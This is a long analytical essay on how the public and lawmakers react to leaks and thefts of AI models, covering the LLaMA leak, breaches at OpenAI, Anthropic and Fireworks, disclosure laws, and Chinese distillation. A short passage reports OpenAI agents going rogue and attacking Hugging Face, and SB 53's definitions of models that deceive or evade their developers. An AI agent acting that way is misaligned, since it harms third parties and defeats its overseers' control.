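Three days after the leak, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that it would lead to a wave of misuse. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they pointed out that models only slightly less capable had been available for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They doubted that the cost of writing held back spammers or propagandists. Spammers need to find the few people who will fall for a scam, and a crude message does this well because only the gullible answer it. They wrote that people should reconsider the risk if reports of malicious use stayed "conspicuously absent" over the next few months.

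Siegel (2023), in *'RedPilled AI'*, described chatbots that 4chan users had built by June to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories, play racist caricatures or produce scenes of extreme violence. The first modified versions had appeared within two weeks of the leak. Siegel feared that such bots would help to radicalise people, but did not document anyone they had radicalised. Some of the bots ran on other companies' AI tools. Alfredo Ortega, who put LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, maintained that he had downloaded the model legitimately.

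The senators' own examples of harm were milder. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with their matches, and Stanford had taken down its public demo of Alpaca after it gave false and troubling answers.

No one has traced a well-known fraud or cyberattack to the leaked files. In July 2023, researchers at the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals sold for writing fraudulent emails. Its developer claimed to have built it on GPT-J, a model that anyone had been able to download since 2021. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, but by then Meta had been giving its models away for more than a year.

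On the evidence so far, Narayanan and Kapoor were closer to the truth than Ladish. But their test is flawed because it depends on people noticing. A competent fraudster would hide the use of a language model, and the victim of a well-written phishing email cannot tell which model wrote it. The leak may have done some harm that nobody will ever connect to it or to Meta, and such harm could hardly have caused a scandal.

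### Meta gives the next one away

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2, with Microsoft as a launch partner. Anyone could now get the weights for free, for research or commercial use. Axios reported in *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) that this time Meta had an acceptable use policy banning illegal uses, harassment and fraud, and that it had paid more attention to safety, with testers inside and outside the company trying to provoke bad answers.

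Llama 2's release made the leak look like an early, disorderly version of Meta's own plan. Unlike the leak, the release was Meta's choice, and Llama 2 came with precautions that the first model lacked. But anyone arguing in August that the public should never have had LLaMA had to explain why Meta was giving away a better model. Even before the release, norms were weak. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, had told VentureBeat in June that there were no "strong community norms about acceptable practice", and he supported the release of models like LLaMA.

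The leak returned to the news in 2024 as a copyright story. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarised a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright to protect its own model while arguing against applying the law to everyone else. People can understand that charge of hypocrisy without knowing anything about AI, and it doesn't depend on the leaked weights having hurt anyone.

### NovelAI and Mistral

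Comparing LLaMA with two other leaks helps show which features of its case were unusual. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making anime pictures. NovelAI had launched its image service only days earlier, and the service's model and source code soon appeared as a torrent on 4chan. The company announced the breach, said it had lost proprietary software, and kept the service running. Hobbyists built many free anime models on the stolen one.

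In January 2024 a user of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, uploaded one called "miqu". It performed so well that people suspected it belonged to Mistral, a French AI company. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. He suggested on the file's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, but did not demand its removal. He also told his followers to expect better models soon. Mistral launched its next flagship the following month.

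NovelAI treated its leak as a crime, while Mistral treated its own almost as free advertising. Neither company faced serious public demands to account for its security. Both were much less famous than Meta, and most of the people who understood what had happened were the ones downloading the files.

### Why so little came of it

The weak reaction to the LLaMA leak has several good explanations. They all applied at once, so the case cannot show how much each one mattered.

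One is that the model was modest. Manning considered it less capable than the best systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and by June an institute in the United Arab Emirates had released an open model that he thought was better. This would not be true of a closed frontier model in 2026. A company that has restricted a model because of the harm it can do to other people's computers cannot call it modest after it is stolen. The company could say only that open models would catch up in a few months.

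Wide access is a weaker explanation than it seems for why the leak caused no scandal. Meta had sent the weights to many outsiders, so few people were shocked when one of them passed the files on, but the senators cited the same fact as proof that Meta should have expected the leak. NovelAI had sent its model to nobody and still escaped a scandal. A closed lab could not use wide access as a defence, because the only outsiders supposed to have its weights are the cloud companies that run its models.

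The benefits to users probably mattered more. Researchers and programmers were the first to understand the leak and would normally have explained to everyone else why it was serious, but many of them were busy running the model. If a thief copied a frontier model and kept it secret, nobody else would gain, so these experts would have no reason to be lenient. Some of them would gain from a public leak, though fewer than in 2023, because a trillion-parameter model is too large to run on a MacBook. Some businesses with the necessary servers would be afraid to use stolen property.

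The absence of victims is the one explanation for the public's indifference to the LLaMA leak that would also apply to a theft from a lab. When the lab discovered the theft, there would probably be no more injured people to interview than there were in March 2023. The leak is consistent with the sceptic's view that attention needs visible victims, but it supports that view only weakly, because the public had so many other reasons not to care.

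## Whether the public would learn of a theft

Anyone could see that LLaMA had leaked because they could download the file. A thief who copies a frontier model and keeps it to himself leaves no such evidence, and the lab may be the only other party that knows. If the lab says nothing, there can be no scandal unless the theft comes out later. People may then condemn the lab for hiding it, even if they forgive the break-in.

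In 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million customers and drivers of Uber, the ride-hailing company, an ordinary sort of breach at the time. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet. It told neither the people affected nor the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating its security. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later. Uber then paid $148 million to settle with the American states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the commission's investigation. Thompson called this kind of offence a "second-order transgression" and thought it could matter more than the original act.

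Concealment can also work for a long time. Soviet officials hid the cause of the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk for more than a decade, and nobody knows how many other secrets never came out. Uber had also broken state laws that require companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. Model weights are not personal data, so a lab could hide the theft of its weights without breaking those laws.

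### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

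The New York Times revealed the incident on 4 July 2024, and The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that OpenAI's executives had kept it from the public because the hacker took no information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual, since they knew of no link to a foreign state.

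The first of these reasons matches a distinction in data-breach laws. The belief about the hacker is a weaker excuse, because a private individual can sell what he has stolen, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out whom he knew.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, for reasons that the two sides dispute and outsiders cannot verify. The company said he had leaked other information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had received a formal warning for taking the memo to the board, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the alleged leak was a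 planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The story faded quickly, although a hidden break-in and a dismissed employee who claimed retaliation would seem to be better material for a scandal than a torrent on 4chan. Fortune (2024) covered it the next day along with another security flaw, a ChatGPT app that had stored users' conversations unencrypted. On 22 July five senators wrote to Sam Altman, mostly about safety testing and whether OpenAI's agreements with its staff kept them from speaking out. One of their questions was about protecting models and research from theft. No official inquiry into the intrusion seems to have followed,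 and no executive lost a job over it.

The Times published the story on Independence Day, a week after the debate that had American reporters asking whether President Biden would stay in the race. Nyhan's findings suggest that an accusation gets less coverage in a week crowded with other news. The intrusion was also more than a year old, and nobody could say what harm it had done.

OpenAI had faced far more anger that May, when Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman said publicly that he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms. That story was also about secrecy, but the former employees could say exactly what they stood to lose. This fits the sceptic's view that a story needs victims to get public attention, though only money and the freedom to criticise the company were at stake.

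The article gave readers little reason to be frightened, because it reported not much evidence that the AI of the time was a significant threat to national security. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times "No, probably not" on whether the theft of her company's latest technology could be hugely harmful to society. A lab that hid the theft of a model it had restricted as dangerous could not credibly say later that it had thought the theft unimportant.

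### Who found the lapses of 2026

The public learned of four lapses at Anthropic in 2026 because outsiders found them or reported them. None involved weights.

The first was the unsecured store of unpublished files that revealed the existence of Claude Mythos in March. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing system and closed the store after *Fortune* asked about it. Days later, the company released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the tool's source code, about half a million lines. A programmer noticed and posted a link. Anthropic again blamed human error and said that no customer data had been exposed. It sent copyright notices to GitHub, as Meta had done with LLaMA, but many people already had copies. The people who understood the lapse best were enjoying it, as the developers who downloaded LLaMA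 had, and were combing the code for features that Anthropic had not announced.

The next lapse was more serious. In April Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, a few members of a private Discord channel gained access the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid credentials. The others guessed the model's online location from the names of earlier models, which they knew from a data breach at Mercor, an Anthropic supplier that recruits people to train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traced the Mercor breach to a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM.

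The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment, and it later ended the group's access. Tom's Hardware contrasted the incident with Anthropic's image as the responsible, safety-first developer. Any lab that has advertised its caution is open to the same charge of hypocrisy.

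The intruders in October were security testers from Cathedral, a startup founded by former employees of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. They were taking part in a program that pays outsiders who find flaws in Anthropic's systems. After trying for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failing, they set AI agents to work on business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. The agents found a way in within 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed the company's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia. This is similar to what the hacker took from OpenAI in 2023.

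Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, and the Washington Post published the story on October 26. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, along with contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code or weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes the company's statement: "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." Anthropic said it had shut off the access the same day. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Anthropic had also informed federal officials.

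The two companies disagree about what the test meant. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the government, so it had a commercial reason to make the finding sound alarming. But Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI startup Cognition, examined the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have done better. A senior administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the "scariest hack" of the period and observed that friendly testers had carried out most of the important hacks so far.

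By contrast, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, published a notice about a break-in it discovered on 6 October, and another in November after hackers had got in again through a cloud provider. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the thieves took billing records, access credentials, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks said the first breach affected a "limited number of customer accounts" and that it had notified every customer concerned.

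The early notices were also too optimistic. Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of access to models or training data, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Investigators later found that the hackers had in some cases reached datasets and partly built models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. This may be the closest any publicly reported case of 2026 comes to weight theft, although the models did not belong to a leading lab. The breach does not seem to have hurt the company much. Fireworks was reportedly negotiating with investors at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July.

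Fireworks had customers to tell about its breach, and some of them had customers of their own. One was Notion, which makes software for organising documents. It heard about the breach on 2 November and published its own notice. Victims of access-key theft also tend to find out from their bills. Infobae describes two companies that were billed when thieves used their stolen keys to run AI models, in one case making about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The security firm Wiz put the cost of the two cases at more than $100,000. The owner of stolen weights gets no such bill, because the thief pays for the computers that run them.

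These cases can't show how often labs keep a lapse secret, because lapses that stayed secret aren't among them. Two reports hint that it happens. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, according to James's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (2026). California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents but admitted more than 80 to investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim.

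### What labs have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
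- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

So a weight theft is reportable only if someone is hurt. That condition was a late addition to the bill, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

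The "catastrophic risk" route has no such condition, but it is narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. If criminals used a stolen model to rob banks of $2 billion but directed the model throughout, the robbery would probably not qualify.

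An unusual exception could arise if AI agents with no human oversight stole weights worth more than $1 billion. SB 53 counts intangible property as property, so the agents' developer might have to report the theft even though nobody was hurt. A court would first have to decide whether copying the weights counts as a loss of property when the company still has the originals.

Even a reportable theft would stay out of public view at first, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual summary, but it will anonymise the incidents and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. The law that requires the reports also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their published safety plans, which must cover the protection of unreleased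 weights. A lab could therefore keep quiet about a theft, but it would take a legal risk if it later praised its own security.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally went further. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and agreed with lawmakers to amend it. As signed, it required developers to report the theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. This test did not require that anyone had been injured, and the theft of a model that its developer considered dangerous would very likely have met it.

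The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. Unauthorised access to weights now counts only if it results in death or injury, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article. The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and will be exempt from public disclosure. The office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2028. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the stricter version will never apply.

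The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to reporting serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP, and the chapter expressly counts the removal of model weights as one, whether or not anyone is injured. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Code does not require anyone to publish these reports.

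American securities rules are different because they exist to inform investors, and the filings are public. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the company must decide this without unreasonable delay. The Attorney General can postpone the filing to protect national security or public safety, normally for no more than 120 days in total. American banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the requirement, partly because they thought early disclosure helped criminals.

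The rule has long applied to Alphabet, Google's owner, and to Meta. It has also applied to Anthropic since the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). Labs whose shares are not publicly traded have no such duty.

### One theft under four sets of rules

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a publicly traded American lab discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The lab operates in California and New York and has signed the European Code. The thief has not published the weights, and nobody has been hurt. On Thursday 4 March the lab's lawyers conclude that the loss is material.

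| Rules | Must the lab report the theft? | Deadline | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because nobody is hurt | None | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because nobody is hurt | None | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Saturday 6 March | The AI Office |
| SEC rule | Yes | Wednesday 10 March | Everyone |

If the Attorney General used the full 120 days, the public might not learn of the theft until 8 July. If open models lag by four months, as Epoch AI estimates, people could by then download one about as good as the stolen model, and the lab could say when it announced the theft that it no longer mattered much.

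If the lab were private, the last row would also read "No", and the public would have to learn of the theft from someone other than the lab. The American state laws would apply to a later injury only if the lab knew that its stolen model had played a part. It might not know, because an attacker has no reason to say which model he used.

The public's best legal protection therefore depends on whether a theft is judged material to investors. A lab could argue that it is not, since the lab's own copy still works, its customers have noticed nothing and the thief does not compete with it. But that argument would be hard to maintain if the lab had already warned investors about such risks, as Anthropic has. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company listed unauthorised access to information about its models as a threat to its business, both from foreign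 states and from employees who had got their jobs under false identities. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warned that a significant safety incident at any frontier developer could cause a "public backlash" against the whole industry.

Cautious companies have also disclosed more than they had to. In January 2024, a week after discovering the breach, Microsoft used the SEC's form to report that Russian state hackers had read some senior executives' email. It did so even though it did not consider the effect on its business material. In March it added that the hackers had since accessed some of its source code.

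Disclosure of this kind could also make investors count as victims. If the share price fell on the news, they would have losses measurable in dollars, and lawyers would quickly seek them out as clients. The public would not have much sympathy for them, but a lawsuit can keep a story in the news for years and force a company to hand over its internal emails about security. If those emails showed that the lab had known of the theft for months, the case would begin to resemble Uber's.

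Without a disclosure, the public would probably have to learn of a theft from someone with inside knowledge, as it learned of the OpenAI intrusion in 2024 from two people who spoke to the Times. OpenAI had told its whole staff about 15 months earlier, in 2023. SB 53 protects staff who report dangers only if their work involves assessing or managing the risks and they go to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, so it would not protect someone who went to a newspaper.

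## When the thief is a foreign state

OpenAI's executives reportedly kept the 2023 intrusion quiet partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual. A theft by China would have been harder to keep quiet, and it might also have been harder to ignore, because people would have had someone to be angry with even if nobody was hurt. The best test of that idea took place long before frontier models existed, at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

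### The Los Alamos affair

In March 1999 the New York Times suggested that China had accelerated its nuclear programme with secrets from Los Alamos, and that an unnamed Chinese-American scientist was responsible. Two days later, according to the American news programme Democracy Now!, the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee. The secrets concerned the W-88, a small warhead for submarine-launched missiles. China had supposedly stolen them in the 1980s, and nobody had been injured as a result.

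The story came at a good time for Republicans. They controlled Congress, had failed to remove President Clinton from office the month before, and had spent two years investigating whether Chinese money had reached Democratic campaigns. In May a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican from California, published the declassified version of its report on Chinese spying. The Cox Report claimed that China had stolen design information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. The committee's Democrats also signed it. The intelligence agencies had been more cautious in April, when they said that espionage had probably sped up China's programme but that they could not determine how much China had obtained.

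On 5 October 1999 Clinton signed a defence bill that created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the Department of Energy, to run the weapons laboratories. The affair was not the only cause, since critics had complained for decades about how the department managed them. Still, Congress reorganised the country's nuclear weapons work over a theft with no known victim, and did so before prosecutors charged Lee, their first defendant, in December.

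When they did, they accused him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data. None of the counts accused him of giving secrets to China. The American Physical Society's *Wen Ho Lee's Settlement* points out that the indictment carefully avoided that charge, which carried the death penalty, and that the evidence for it had already begun to collapse. What Lee had done was download 806 megabytes of data from Los Alamos onto computer tapes, seven of which were missing. (The trillion-parameter model described earlier would take up more than 1,200 times as much space.)

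Lee had been free for the nine months between his dismissal and his indictment, as a member of the House complained in the Congressional Record (2000). He then spent nine months in solitary confinement, shackled and under constant light. According to The Nation's *No Defense*, the government claimed that releasing him could put "hundreds of millions of lives" at risk, then agreed to release him a week later. By then an FBI agent had recanted testimony that Lee had behaved deceptively. The government also faced a deadline to hand over thousands of pages about why it had singled him out, as the New York Times reported in *U.S. to Reduce Case Against Scientist to a Single Charge*.

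On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count. Judge James Parker sentenced him to 278 days, one day less than he had already served, and apologised to him. Parker said that the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation" (ABC News, *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*), but he also told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment (The New York Times, *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case*, 2000). The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, defended the plea as the best chance of finding out what had happened to the data (*Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh*). Lee swore that he had never passed it to anyone, and nobody has shown otherwise.

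By the end, the person the public could see suffering was Lee, the accused. The Times published a long note about the faults in its coverage. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks of private information about him. The new agency remained after the case against him ended, but it has not always kept intruders out. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences of a plant it oversaw in Tennessee and reached the building that stored weapons-grade uranium.

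The affair is good evidence that a foreign culprit can keep a scandal going for several months even without a victim. It is weaker evidence about a stolen model, because Americans already knew what a nuclear warhead could do to them. The laboratory also belonged to the federal government, so Clinton's opponents could blame his administration for anything that went missing from it. A president's opponents would find it harder to blame him for a private company's poor security, unless he had refused to regulate it.

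### Linwei Ding

The AI company case most like Lee's is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal account on Google's cloud service. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that his second indictment covered more than 1,000 files and that prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. They would have helped someone build a facility for training models, but none were reported to contain model weights.

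Meanwhile, Ding negotiated with a Chinese start-up called Rongshu and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it appear that he was at work.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. An FBI official called the verdict the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

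That distinction lasted less than seven months. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria kept the trade-secret convictions but considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

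Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets about self-driving cars from Google and later worked for Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in 2020 (Justice Department, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). The cases differ too much to compare the sentences closely, but the courts evidently did not treat Ding's crime as the worse one because of its connection with China.

Ding's case had a Chinese connection, a dishonest insider and one of the best-known companies in the world, but it did not become a scandal for Google. A hostile politician could have attacked the company over the uploads, which went on for almost a year, or the badge trick, which was hardly sophisticated. Yet the coverage was mainly about Ding, and Congress does not seem to have demanded an explanation from Google's executives. The public first heard of the theft when prosecutors charged him in 2024, so he was already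 being held to account. There was also no missing object, whereas Los Alamos had seven missing tapes and, for most of 1999, a suspect whom nobody had charged.

### The distillation campaigns

In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models by training on their answers, a method called distillation. In February, Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (Fortune, 2026).

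In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. Many ordinary programmers use Claude that much, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to detect. Anthropic called this the largest attack of its kind that it knew of, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

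In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. It estimates that they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Saying that the government likely knew about the copying is a much weaker claim than saying that it ordered it.

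The advisory also contains a dating error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating. The mistake doesn't refute the general charge, but China's defenders can cite it, and outsiders cannot check the agencies' evidence.

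China has rejected the claim that its developers used distillation unfairly. In July it warned that it would answer any American penalties with its own (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, Bloomberg). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had just accused Moonshot of improperly using American models to build Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions.

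Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, responded quickly with plans for an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms caught doing this. Republic World's *Why Anthropic Accused Alibaba Of Illegally Accessing Claude AI Model* reported that it was unclear whether the amendment would make it into the final version, and described a related House bill with support from both parties. Alibaba's American shares fell only a little over 3% on the news.

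Two House committees then published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation that included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. In its foreword, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The report also found that American companies like Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

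The popularity of Chinese models makes it harder to stir public anger over distillation. American businesses now benefit from models that Chinese companies may have built partly from the outputs of American ones, much as programmers benefited from the leaked LLaMA. In July, dozens of technology companies urged the government not to restrict open models. They included OpenAI, which had itself accused Chinese companies of distillation.

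Distillation also makes a weaker scandal than the theft of weights. Kevin Wolf, a former official in charge of export controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". Anthropic is an awkward victim, too, because music publishers are suing it for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude, in one case over more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic defends this as fair use, and copyright law may well treat training on lyrics differently from distillation, but the public may not care about the difference.

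### Khanna's letters

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the House, is the senior Democrat on its select committee on China. On 30 September 2026 he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their model weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper noted in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report, that few thefts of weights by malicious actors are known.

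Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. He told Reuters that he knew the people who run these companies and did not think they could be trusted. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond, and none of the five seems to have published a reply since.

Khanna's letters resemble the one that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta after the LLaMA leak, but he didn't wait for a known theft. If a lab tells him that its weights are safe and a thief copies them the following year, he will have the answer on file. Even a refusal would be useful to him. Lawmakers can use such letters to get a company to commit itself to an answer without passing a law.

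### Officials and everyone else

So far, mostly officials, lawmakers and the companies themselves have reacted to Chinese copying of American AI. The wider public may be paying more attention than this suggests, but a bill in Congress or an NSA advisory isn't evidence of that, because the people who write such documents worry about China as part of their job. In 1999, too, the Cox Report and the new agency may have shown what Congress thought more clearly than what voters thought.

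The Pew Research Center found in the spring of 2025 that 77% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China. That could make an accusation against China easier to believe, much as dislike of a president contributed to the scandals that Nyhan counted. But people who dislike China already have plenty of reasons, including its part in the origin of COVID-19, and one more accusation may not change their opinion much. Americans also can't vote against the Chinese government, as they could against the president in Nyhan's study, so politicians who want to use the anger have to direct it at someone in the United States.

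### Whom people would blame

Accusing China could shield the lab that lost its weights from blame. The lab can present itself as a patriotic victim of a foreign intelligence service, and RAND's view that no one could reliably stop such a service in 2024 would support that defense. Anthropic's requests to Congress in June fit this pattern. It asked for help sharing threat information, tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips, and penalties for Chinese labs. None of these measures would have imposed security requirements on Anthropic.

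The House report takes a similar approach. It recommends building an American alternative to Chinese models, finding out which models companies are running and penalising illicit extraction. It also makes several proposals for sharing threat information and strengthening defences. All three main recommendations in the September advisory were for American companies, which the agencies asked to detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers and share intelligence. This amounts to polite criticism of the companies' defences. "We strongly urge AI companies to take immediate steps to safeguard their platforms", said CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

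American officials blamed Microsoft for a 2023 breach even though they linked the hackers to China. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before the House Homeland Security Committee, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security.

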